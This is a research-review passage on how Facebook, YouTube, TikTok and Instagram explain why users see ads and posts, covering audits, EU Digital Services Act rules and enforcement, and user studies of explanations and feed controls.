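Blendle's researchers could change the inputs to their own ranking and see how the order of the articles changed. Outsiders cannot do that to Facebook or TikTok, but they can audit the reasons these platforms give by comparing them with facts they know from buying an advertisement or running an account. Researchers who buy an advertisement know whom they asked the platform to reach, and those who run an account can record everything they watch, like and write with it.

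Laboratory experiments mostly use explanations that researchers wrote or generated for the study, whereas an audit checks the explanations that a platform's users get, including any errors. An audit can prove a reason false or incomplete much more easily than it can prove it faithful, because the researcher can see what an account did but not how the model made its choice. Suppose TikTok explains a video with "You commented on similar videos" to an account that has never posted a comment. The researcher can show that this reason is false without access to the model. If the account has watched 40 cooking videos and the reason is "You watched similar videos", the statement is true, but those 40 videos may not have influenced the choice.

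### The three processes behind an advertisement

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues separate three processes that decide which advertisement a Facebook user sees. Take a made-up shop in Lyon that sells running shoes:

1. Inferring traits. Facebook collects data about a woman in Lyon, such as the pages she likes and the websites she visits. An algorithm turns the data into attributes, such as an interest in marathons.
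2. Choosing an audience. The shop asks for women aged 25 to 40 who live near Lyon and are interested in marathons. It also sets a bid and a goal, such as reaching as many people as possible.
3. Matching. When someone in that audience could see an advertisement, Facebook runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach them.

At the time of the audit, Facebook explained the first two processes in different places. The "Why am I seeing this?" button on each advertisement explained the advertiser's choice of audience. A separate Ad Preferences Page listed attributes that Facebook had inferred about the user. Neither covered the auction, and Andreou and colleagues left it out of their study because its result depends on every competing advertiser and every available user.

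Even a complete and correct text behind the button would therefore explain only why the woman was eligible to see the shoe advertisement. She was probably eligible to see many others, and a bookshop could have had its advertisement shown instead by bidding more.

### Buying advertisements to check the reasons

Andreou and colleagues first recruited 35 co-workers and family members, mostly in Europe, to install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 advertisements with their explanations. The researchers could read these explanations but did not know what targeting the advertisers had asked for. They therefore placed their own advertisements, for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at the people who had installed the extension. To win the auctions, they usually bid €25 per 1,000 views when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant,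 and the researchers collected 254 explanations from 14 participants.

Most explanations had two parts. The first gave "one reason" for the advertisement, such as an interest in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and mentioned age, gender and location as possibilities.

The first part never named more than one attribute. In 51 campaigns the researchers had required two attributes and in 28 they had required three, and everyone who saw the advertisements had all of them. Facebook's choice of which attribute to name followed a pattern:

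- When the attributes were of the same kind, the text named the one that more people had. For an audience interested in both video games (915 million people) and photography (659 million), it named video games. This happened in all 52 explanations from 23 campaigns.
- When the kinds differed, a demographic attribute came first, then an interest, then the advertiser's own contact list, and last a behaviour. The researchers tested this with 61 campaigns, although some combinations appeared in only one to three of them.

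#### How a true reason can hide a sensitive one

Facebook's list of behaviours included "multicultural affinity", with an attribute for Americans whose activity matched a Hispanic affinity. Suppose a lender wants to offer expensive loans to people with this attribute, and also requires them to belong to the "Millennials" audience, which Facebook treats as demographic.

If the pattern holds, recipients will read that they are seeing the advertisement because Facebook thinks they are millennials. This is true, since the lender asked for millennials, but the explanation omits the attribute that might worry recipients or a regulator. Recipients will therefore conclude that the lender is advertising to young adults in general.

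The extra condition excludes the lender's older customers, but a more common attribute would exclude almost no one. Andreou and colleagues give the example of using Facebook on any mobile device, an attribute that covered 2 billion people. They warn that an advertiser could add such an attribute to hide the real criterion.

Naming the most common attribute also informs users poorly when the advertiser is honest. If 900 of every 1,000 users have one targeted attribute and 10 have another, the second narrows the audience far more. Andreou and colleagues suggest ranking attributes by rarity or sensitivity. A full list would be even safer for detecting discrimination, but it might overwhelm someone who is merely curious.

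#### What else was missing or misleading

Advertisers can also exclude people who have an attribute. In three campaigns that did this, the explanation never mentioned the exclusion. Andreou and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which showed that advertisers could exclude users by race from housing advertisements. An explanation attached to the advertisement is a weak safeguard against this, because the excluded users, who would most want to know, never see the advertisement.

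Some explanations contained a reason that the advertiser had not given. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that they "may" want to reach people living in or near the recipient's location. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook presented the location only as a possibility. They do not think Facebook intended to mislead anyone, but a recipient who does not notice the word "may" will form a false belief about the advertiser.

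Facebook gave even less detail about data from outside companies. About 45% of the ready-made attributes for American users came from data brokers, which collect information such as income and purchases. When the researchers used an attribute from the broker Acxiom, the explanation mentioned Acxiom but not the attribute. When advertisers uploaded a customer list, Facebook did not say whether they had used a phone number, an email address or something else.

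The Ad Preferences Page did not fill these gaps. It left out attributes from data brokers because, a Facebook representative said, Facebook had not collected that data. Andreou and colleagues judged 97% of the reasons it gave for listed interests too vague. For example, a user might read that an interest came from liking a related page, but not which page, and would have to guess the source if they wanted to remove the interest. The researchers found no false reasons when they tested a new account that had liked 22 pages.

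#### One campaign, two explanations

Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023) used the same method to expose a problem on YouTube in *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising*. They bought an ad campaign from Google, YouTube's owner, and chose the videos on which it should appear. Ten were for adults and ten came from YouTube Kids, a selection of videos for children.

On the adult videos, the explanation correctly said that the advertisement was chosen because of the video the person was watching. On the children's videos, it said that personalisation was off and that the advertisement depended on other factors, such as the time or the viewer's location. In both cases, the researchers had chosen the specific videos on which to advertise. Medjkoune and colleagues accept that the second explanation is not necessarily wrong, but it hides that an advertiser picked that particular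 children's video. A parent who read it would have no reason to suspect that someone was deliberately advertising to their child.

### When the advertiser leaves the choice to AI

A template that reports the advertiser's targeting choices can be informative only if the advertiser makes such choices. Meta, which owns Facebook, now offers Advantage+ Audiences, a tool that finds an audience without detailed instructions from the advertiser. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, describe how the tool uses people's past purchases and browsing, and the behaviour of similar users, to decide who sees an advertisement.

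Suppose a dentist in Tucson uses such a tool and specifies only adults in the United States. The system might learn that people who recently searched for toothache remedies tend to book appointments, and show them the advertisement. An explanation written from the old template can then include only that the dentist wants to reach people aged 18 and older in the United States. This is accurate, but roughly the whole adult population meets those conditions. The template covers the second of the three processes but not the matching, which is now the reason this person sees the advertisement.

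Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of this in early 2024. They had 201 Facebook users share the advertisements in their feeds, along with the explanations, in three rounds about a week apart. From the 3,868 advertisements, they picked out those for local products and services, using clues such as a town's name or a local phone number. They expected the explanations for these to mention a local area or some relevant activity by the user.

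The explanations for 67% of the local advertisements were generic, meaning they gave only age, gender, language or a location as broad as the United States. Another 17% named an interest, and 16% named an activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website. Users can do little with a generic explanation because it doesn't point to any setting they could change.

Castleman and Korolova found that most of the explanations were generic, but they only hypothesized a link to Advantage+. Meta does not disclose which advertisements use the tool, and the researchers had not bought these advertisements, so they did not know what the advertisers had asked for. Some local businesses may have chosen a broad audience themselves, or Facebook's explanations may have left out narrower choices, as they did in the 2018 audit. Researchers could test the hypothesis by buying the same advertisement twice, once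 with detailed instructions and once with Advantage+, and comparing the explanations.

#### Meta's changes to the text

Facebook has changed its explanations since Andreou and colleagues' audit. Castleman and Korolova report that in 2023 Meta added a section called "Your activity", which lists the user's earlier actions that influenced the delivery of the advertisement. Meta produces this list with machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the advertisements, and it presented the section as an increase in transparency. Meta also removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, after legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing advertisements and public pressure over political ones.

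The new section could explain part of the matching, which the older text left out. But Castleman and Korolova's three categories describe the advertiser's criteria, so their results do not show how informative the activity list is. The list is also one model's explanation of another, so its faithfulness needs a separate test. An auditor would have to run two accounts whose histories differ in only one listed activity and check whether the advertisements change.

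### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

Ordinary posts have no advertiser, so the reason has to come from the recommender. TikTok gives reasons through its "Why this video" feature, which users open by tapping the Share icon and then a question mark, according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’*. In a post quoted by Social Media Today, TikTok wrote that it had tried to make the technical details easier to understand by breaking them into reasons. These include user interactions, such as watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching, and the accounts a person follows.

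A journalist for the news site dot.LA tried the feature and got the reasons "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The journalist had shared recipes with friends, but could not tell whether "similar" referred to the recipes, a Christmas song or the number of likes. A reason like this is hard to use and almost impossible to check, because any two videos have something in common.

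Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppets, which are accounts that a program controls, to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They compared those reasons with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

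This is stronger evidence than the missing attributes on Facebook, because the statement is about the account's own history and is untrue. The audit doesn't show what went wrong. The program that writes the text may receive only a signal that some kind of interaction mattered, and pick a sentence from the group without checking which interaction took place. A real user might never notice, since few people remember every video they have commented on.

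Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. A reason given for every video cannot explain why TikTok chose one video over another. In Social Media Today's *How TikTok's algorithm works as explained by TikTok*, the company says the user's country setting has less influence than interactions or information about the video. Popularity within a country is not quite the same as the country setting, but TikTok's description does not support treating location as a main reason every time.

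For many TikTok videos, an accurate reason might not mention the user's behaviour. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found that only about 30% to 50% of videos in TikTok feeds reflected the user's interests and interactions, as cited in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). For some of the remaining videos, the accurate reason may be that TikTok is testing whether the user likes something new. The 2024 paper also proposes using its own model of the feed to generate more detailed explanations.

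#### How long an audit stays valid

Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025 and found that much had changed. Watching a video now influenced the feed most, whereas an audit from over three years earlier had found that following an account did. The results also depended on small choices, such as the topics the accounts watched and how the researchers measured personalisation.

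They also requested the data that TikTok held about their accounts, and found signs that its recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. An auditor who didn't know this could mistake a correct explanation for a false one, or the reverse. If TikTok had discarded a sock puppet's likes, for example, an explanation that left them out would be correct. The false reason about comments does not have this problem, because the account had made no comments.

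The 34% figure, however, describes TikTok when Mousavi and colleagues collected their data, and TikTok may have corrected the text since then. The two Facebook audits may also be out of date.

### Whether users can act on the reasons

A reason can help users control what they see if it leads to a setting that works. Meta presents its explanations as a way to reach such settings, and auditors have tested one such setting on Facebook and one on TikTok.

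#### "See less" on Facebook

Facebook promises that users who press the "See less" button for an advertising topic will get fewer advertisements about it, and that advertisers will be unable to target them by their interest in it. Castleman and Korolova tested the button for parenting and for body weight control, two topics that can distress people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. They asked a randomly chosen half of the participants on each topic to press the button.

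The table shows the average share of advertisements related to the topic. The researchers counted loosely related advertisements as half.

| | Parenting: no action | Parenting: "See less" | Weight: no action | Weight: "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.0% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Right after pressing the button | 12.3% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| One week later | 19.1% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 11.4% |

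The changes from the first round to the last did not differ significantly between people who pressed the button and people who did not, for either topic. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. The results are less conclusive, because for both topics the changes were more favourable among people who pressed the button. Advertisements related to parenting fell by 2.4 points with the button and rose by 6.1 without it. Only 46 people pressed the button for parenting and 28 for weight, and each person shared seven or eight advertisements per round, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

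The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related advertisements to visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers. These visits made it possible to observe a reduction, but they also let the companies reach participants without using the interest that the button blocks. Users who keep visiting such sites might reasonably expect some of these advertisements, although Facebook promised fewer of them.

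Among the people who pressed the button for parenting, women aged 25 to 45 fared worse than the others. Their average share of related advertisements rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while the others' fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. After a correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.085) but not by the usual one of 0.05. For weight control, the two groups did not differ significantly.

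In the last round, most explanations for advertisements on the two topics were generic. A person who had asked to see fewer parenting advertisements and then saw one for nappies usually could not learn from the explanation why it had appeared.

#### "Not Interested" on TikTok

TikTok users can mark a video "Not Interested" from the Share menu or by pressing on the video for a few seconds. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this button using a new method for copying accounts. They recorded the data sent to TikTok as videos played on one account, then sent the same data from new accounts. TikTok then showed the copies about as many videos on the topic being studied as it showed the original. The researchers could therefore treat identical accounts differently and attribute later differences in their feeds to the treatment.

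They first taught accounts to like cooking, fitness or sports betting. After watching 25 videos from a search on cooking, for instance, an account found that 89 of the next 200 videos in its feed were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that had shown no interest. In a preliminary test on cooking, the researchers then compared three ways for the copies to behave:

- Copies that kept watching cooking videos got them in 30.5% of their feeds.
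- Copies that skipped the videos got them in 16%.
- Copies that marked them "Not Interested" got them in 4.75%, which was not significantly different from accounts with no history.

The button therefore works well while a person keeps using it. The main experiment, with five runs for each topic, gave less consistent results. In that experiment, some accounts also went back to watching a topic after rejecting it for 200 videos. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

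| | Button significantly better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), a report by the researchers' university, warns that unwanted topics may return within minutes after users stop pressing the button. However, the accounts where this happened had also started watching the topic again. Some users would want TikTok to respond to that change of behaviour, but someone trying to give up betting would want the request to hold even if they watched betting videos in a moment of weakness.

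The sock puppets were also more persistent than most people, and they never liked a video, followed anyone or replaced the old interest with a new one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not dispute users' reports that the button did not work for them. A drop from about 30 cooking videos in 100 to about 5 is easy to measure, but someone who wanted no cooking videos may still be dissatisfied.

### What European law requires

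The European Union's Digital Services Act has different rules for advertisements and for other recommended content. For advertisements, Article 26 requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see the advertisement, and about how to change those parameters where that is possible. Users must be able to reach this information directly and easily from the advertisement. This wording comes from Prighter's online copy of the Act, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

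An introductory passage of the Act, in Prighter's *Recital 68*, adds that the explanation should cover the main criteria used for profiling and the method used to present the advertisement, such as whether it depends on the surrounding content. Medjkoune and colleagues argue that YouTube's explanation of advertisements on children's videos is not "meaningful" in the sense of Article 26. The recital supports them, since the advertisement depended entirely on the video and the explanation mentioned only other factors.

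Article 26 also bans advertisements that rely on profiling with special categories of personal data, according to draft guidance quoted by Zard, Goga and colleagues. These categories include health, religion and ethnic origin. An explanation that named only the most common attribute would not help users discover a breach.

Article 27 covers recommenders and requires much less in explanations of individual decisions. Platforms must set out the main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language, and any options for changing them. According to Prighter's copy of the Act, this description must explain why the platform suggests certain information and include the most significant criteria. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, reads the article as requiring platforms to state the relative importance of the parameters but not to list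 every one.

Article 27(1) requires a global explanation, in the sense used at the start of this report. A platform could comply by stating that watch time matters more than location, without explaining why it recommended a particular video. TikTok's "Why this video" therefore goes further than the article requires, and a false reason there does not by itself show that the terms and conditions are inadequate. The Act has separate rules on the reasons platforms must give when they restrict a user's content.

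Article 27(3) requires platforms to give users straightforward and transparent options to change their recommender preferences, according to The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems* (2026). Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers behind the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that does not work as described is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that violates the Act. His view is not a legal ruling, and TikTok had not responded to the site's request for comment by publication.

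#### Enforcement through 2026

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, lists three grounds for the fine: deceptive design, shortcomings in advertising transparency and failure to give researchers access to data. Advertising transparency covers more than the reasons shown to users, so the fine does not establish that X's explanations of individual advertisements were inadequate.

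Later cases came closer to recommenders, but mostly concerned other duties:

- In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to its recommender systems, including a planned switch to one based on the company's AI model Grok. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* shows that this part concerns the assessment and reduction of risks under Articles 34, 35 and 42, and not Article 27.
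- In February 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against the online shop Shein. The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes a lack of transparency in its recommenders among the concerns, along with addictive design and illegal products.
- In May 2026, Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations into Meta, one for Facebook and one for Instagram. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) names Article 27(3) and the ban on manipulative design in Article 25(1).

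The Irish cases are the most relevant to users' control over their feeds. They follow a complaint that campaign groups filed in April 2025 (EDRi, *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, 2026). The regulator will examine whether users can easily find and choose a feed that is not based on profiling, and whether the design steers them away from it. Meta denies breaking the law and points out that it announced such an option in 2023 (Irish Examiner, *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*). If the regulator finds a violation, Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover (Carolan, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, 2026).

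None of these actions is a ruling on whether the reason given for a particular advertisement or post was true. However, according to Freshfields, Article 40 of the Act requires the largest platforms to give regulators and approved researchers access to data. With records of what the recommender used for each video, they could investigate questions that an outside audit cannot settle, such as whether the 40 cooking videos in the earlier example had any influence.

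## What users make of feed and advertising explanations

An audit can establish that the reason a platform gives is false, but researchers have to ask users how they interpret it. Surveys and interviews are good evidence of what users believe, prefer and find disturbing, but poor evidence of how a feed works, because participants cannot see inside it. They are also only weak evidence of what users will do later.

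### What people already believe

Users have ideas about how a feed works before they read any explanation of it. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a taxonomy of the notices and buttons that refer to a platform's decisions, calls these ideas folk theories. Users form them from the few signals an interface gives and from their own experience.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five did not know that an algorithm left some of their friends' posts out of their News Feed, Facebook's main list of posts. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

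The researchers then showed participants all their friends' posts from up to a week, next to the ones Facebook had put in their feeds. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought inactive had been posting. Some had taken a friend's silence as a sign that the two of them were not close. A "Why am I seeing this?" button could not have corrected that belief, because it explains only the posts that appear.

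The other 15 participants knew about the filtering, mostly because they had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others. Several acted on their own theories, for example by ignoring people whose posts they wanted to see less often. Some of these theories may have been right, but Facebook gave users no clear way to check. Other people think the algorithm has little influence on what they see. In focus groups described by Columbia Journalism Review, one participant insisted that what they saw was up to them, and another said that friends had more power over the feed than the algorithm.

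Seeing the hidden posts angered or disappointed 19 of the 40 participants, but by the end of the session 21 appreciated the filtering. Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were as satisfied with the feed as before or more so, and 21 said they had begun trying to influence what they saw, for instance by choosing more carefully what to "like". One person felt less snubbed when a post got no response after learning that many friends had probably never seen it.

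These changes are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. The participants had also seen posts that were missing from their feeds, which is much stronger evidence than a sentence stating that Facebook ranks posts by relevance.

### What written explanations of a feed made clearer

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, compared several kinds of written explanation of News Feed in an online experiment. All of them made participants more aware of how the system works. They also helped people decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less helpful for judging whether the system's output was correct, or whether its behaviour was sensible and consistent.

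One likely reason is that a general description gives people nothing to compare the output with. A user who reads that Facebook favours posts from friends whose posts they often comment on can conclude that commenting gives them some control. But they can't judge whether Facebook was right to leave out a cousin's wedding photographs unless they know the cousin posted them.

The kind of explanation may also matter. According to notes on the paper at jzhao.xyz, Rader and colleagues distinguish "how" explanations, which describe a system's reasoning and data, from "why" explanations, which justify the system without disclosing how it works. A made-up example of a "why" explanation is "We rank posts so that you don't miss what matters to you." A reader could feel better informed by this without learning anything about how the posts are ranked.

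The experiment measured beliefs and judgments, and people's firm opinions about bias can be wrong. A text that falsely described the feed as neutral might also help readers decide whether it is biased.

### Advertising reasons that are too vague or too precise

In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* (Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues, 2018), 32 people from the San Francisco area looked at advertisements on their own devices and read the explanations from at least five advertisers. Only five participants had known that such explanations existed. The table shows how many people expressed each reaction.

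| Reaction | Participants (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Confused by vague explanations | 20 |
| Preferred explanations with specific information | 22 |
| Thought advertisers were being vague on purpose | 6 |
| Found vague explanations creepy | 7 |
| Found mentions of the exact products they had viewed creepy | 4 |
| Disliked explanations that did not feel personal enough | 24 |

These are counts of what came up in long conversations, so they show the range of reactions better than they show how common each is among users in general.

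A vague explanation can reinforce a false theory because it fits almost any theory. Some participants already believed that advertisers went through their emails or listened to their phone calls. When they read only that an advertisement reflected their "interests" or "browsing activity", they took the lack of detail as a sign that the advertiser was hiding something. A specific explanation, such as "you visited this shop's website and live near San Francisco", gives suspicious readers an alternative to consider, but it can correct their theory only if it is true. TikTok's false reason about comments could only have replaced one mistaken belief with another.

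Precise explanations also caused problems. One participant was alarmed to learn that an advertisement had appeared because close friends had birthdays coming up. Most people were satisfied with a moderate amount of detail, such as an interest in personal finance plus an age range and a location, and did not ask which pages had revealed the interest.

#### Explanations that users wrote themselves

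Eslami and colleagues also had participants write the explanations they would like to receive. Participants did this before and after using Facebook's tools to target an advertisement at people like themselves, so the second time they knew the exact criteria. One man targeted young people who were interested in music, had a certain income and rented their homes. His explanation mentioned only youth and music because he did not want an advertiser to repeat the rest back to him. A woman who had selected both "millennial" and an age range of 20 to 30 kept "millennial" because she took some pride in the word.

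These preferences are reasonable when the advertisement is for headphones. But an explanation that followed them would leave out the kind of information that auditors criticised Facebook for omitting. Someone who sees an advertisement for an expensive loan because of their income has good reason to want to know that, even if they would find it unpleasant to read. Interviews about which details people dislike reading therefore do not settle which details a platform should disclose.

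Eleven participants wrote their explanations as advertisements, such as one that offered a summer dress collection to a reader interested in fashion. Eslami and colleagues see this as a way to get more people to read explanations. But it would also make the explanation part of the sales pitch, and recommender researchers have long recognised that persuading users can conflict with informing them. Eslami and colleagues also warn that a satisfying explanation may be misleading or completely false, and that studies like theirs cannot detect this without an audit.

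#### More detail, and what it costs advertisers

Wei and colleagues (2020) compared several new versions of Twitter's advertising explanations, including a detailed text, a detailed visual and a deliberately "creepy" one. *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?* (Lee, Logas and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants preferred the more detailed versions. This fits the interviews, in which far more people complained about vagueness than about precision. However, *The Pursuit of Transparency and Control* (Wilkinson, Namara and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on advertising explanations, found significant inconsistencies over how platforms should explain advertisements.

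Advertisers have a reason to prefer less detail, because an explanation can reduce sales by informing the reader. The Intercept (2018) reports an experiment in which explanations appeared automatically with targeted advertisements. The advertisements became less effective when the explanation revealed that companies had tracked people across websites. This result supports what people said about intrusive texts, and it is based on the advertisements' effectiveness rather than on stated preferences.

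### When people want a reason, and what they ask for

Lee and colleagues studied when people want advertisements explained. For four weeks, 60 people used a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and asked about some of them within two hours. Participants wanted an explanation for about 30% of 4,251 advertisements. Their impressions, such as how they thought companies had collected their data, predicted this better than the properties of the advertisement or what they were doing at the time.

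In interviews with 36 users, people often wanted to test a theory, for instance that a device had overheard a conversation. A standard text about age and location does not show whether such a theory is right. To rule it out, a platform would have to state which data it had not used, and the reader would have to believe it.

The 30% measures the interest participants expressed when asked. Saying yes in a questionnaire takes less effort than finding and reading an explanation, and few of Blendle's readers looked at the reasons beside their articles. Lee and colleagues also presented every advertisement as targeted, although some were not, so participants sometimes wanted an explanation for targeting that had not happened.

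In *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) asked similar questions about Facebook's recommendations in general. They interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. Most wanted explanations mainly for unfamiliar or unwelcome content, and several also wanted to know how Facebook used their personal data. Participants asked for short texts without technical language. As an example of a good explanation, one participant suggested telling the user that Facebook recommended a group because they belonged to a similar one with eight of the same members.

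The requests partly conflict. One person wanted every advertisement to show a reason immediately, while others wanted explanations only on request. One or two sentences also leave little room to explain how Facebook collects and uses data. Haque and colleagues suggest letting users choose how much to see. This would suit people with different tastes but would rely on them to open the longer version.

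Because few participants had seen such explanations, the researchers asked them to imagine the ones they wanted and describe what effect these would have. Some expected to trust Facebook more and waste less time. Others said, more cautiously, that they could not know until they had tried them. All the participants were 40 or younger, and most were students. The paper cites web pages accessed in November 2022, so the interviews may be considerably older than the publication date suggests.

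### Knowledge of algorithms, and doubt about disclosure

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to judge explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, presented in short descriptions of situations. People with more algorithmic literacy (a better understanding of how algorithmic systems work) rated the explanations more favourably. This difference was larger than any difference between platforms or styles of explanation.

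Alam and colleagues conclude that users need education as well as better design. Their result supports this but does not prove it, because the researchers could not randomly assign how much participants knew about algorithms. People who know more may also be younger, more interested in technology or fonder of social media. A direct test would teach a randomly chosen half of the participants how recommenders work before showing everyone the same explanations.

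Someone who knows how recommenders work may also find the explanation "you watched similar videos" clear because they fill its gaps with their own knowledge. Readers in the disease experiment similarly read more into the charts than the charts showed.

Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms worked. A person can find an explanation clear and adequate for a single video and still suspect that it leaves something out. The audits support that suspicion, although the participants who expressed it may not have noticed any particular omission.

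### Lists of interests that users can edit

A platform can also show users a list of what it has inferred about them and let them change it. The list describes the user's profile and does not explain why any single post was shown, so it is not a local explanation. Users can judge its entries more easily than most reasons given for a post, since they know more about their own interests than about how posts are ranked.

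Users sometimes accept wrong inferences about themselves. When Eslami and colleagues showed 32 participants the interests that Facebook had inferred for advertising, 23 tried to justify entries that were wrong. One man thought "Minneapolis" was listed because he liked the musician Prince, and seven people blamed themselves for giving Facebook too little information. Some accepted mistakes that flattered them. As they saw more errors, 26 participants came to see the algorithm as less capable than they had believed. One participant realised that Facebook had probably inferred an interest in kayaking from the travel app Kayak.

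This corrected the belief that algorithms know everything, and some people found it reassuring. It could also lead them to underestimate the algorithms, because such lists typically show only a small part of the information a company holds. A silly list does not prove that the system choosing the advertisements is equally poor. The study did not follow participants to see how long their change of mind lasted.

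#### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Instagram's version, Your Algorithm, lists topics based on a person's activity in the app, and users can add or remove them. Instagram began testing it for short videos (Reels) in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026). In November, Meta published a guide to the controls (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

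Meta's engineers describe the system behind the list in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026). It works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes interests from the user's recent activity.
2. The system looks for events in the user's history that support each interest, and drops interests with too little support.
3. Instagram shows a ranked selection of the remaining interests.
4. If the user adds or removes a topic, the system stores that choice separately, so that later guesses cannot overrule it.

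When someone adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, gives them extra weight in the ranking and can reserve one of the top places for them. The topic therefore affects the recommendations directly, unlike a reason that a language model writes after a film has been chosen. But the list is only one part of the recommender, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that it reveals the whole system.

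They asked 393 users to rate the displayed interests, and users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 entries accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested and 29% reflected passing interests. Self-report is a suitable measure here, although users' tendency to justify wrong entries may have raised the figure. The ratings also cover only the displayed entries, and a list can look accurate while omitting much of what a person likes. In a separate test, requiring at least three supporting events made the profiles more precise but cut the share of reference interests they contained from 46.2% to 28.7%.

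#### Whether editing gives people control

Guo and colleagues have better evidence that edits had an effect, because they measured what Instagram delivered. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the parts of the system that act on additions lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

The two figures also suggest that about 46% of new interests would have received a matching video even if users had not added them. That is more than half of the apparent successes, though the estimate is rough because the two measures differ slightly. A user who adds "painting" and sees a watercolour lesson that afternoon will naturally credit the edit, but cannot tell whether it made the difference. People could therefore report feeling more in control than they are.

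The evidence on removing topics is less complete. In another randomised experiment, removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often with a stronger filter than with the existing one, but this relative figure doesn't show how often they still reappear.

It is also unclear how much people valued the videos they had asked for. They liked 11.55% of recommendations that matched an added interest, compared with 9.90% of the others. But they were slightly more likely to skip the matching ones within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each. These figures compare different videos, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

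Some users want control that choosing topics does not give them. According to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026), the feature does not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) noted that further experiments still failed to address some of users' biggest requests. Facebook users in the 2015 interviews cared a good deal about whose posts they saw, which a list of topics does not cover. When they could rearrange their feeds, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17% of the posts.

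#### Whether the lists improve understanding

Guo and colleagues call a list legible if people can judge whether its entries match their interests. This is a narrower aim than helping people understand the recommender, and they did not test whether the list did that or made users feel more in control. To find out, researchers could show the list to a random half of users and ask everyone to predict how their feed would change if they removed a topic.

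*PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns users' actions into explicit preferences and lets them inspect the results. Ten people compared three versions with increasingly rich controls. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the results than on how much effort the controls took. This suggests that Instagram could help users see the effect of editing a topic by showing which videos that topic had brought into their feed.

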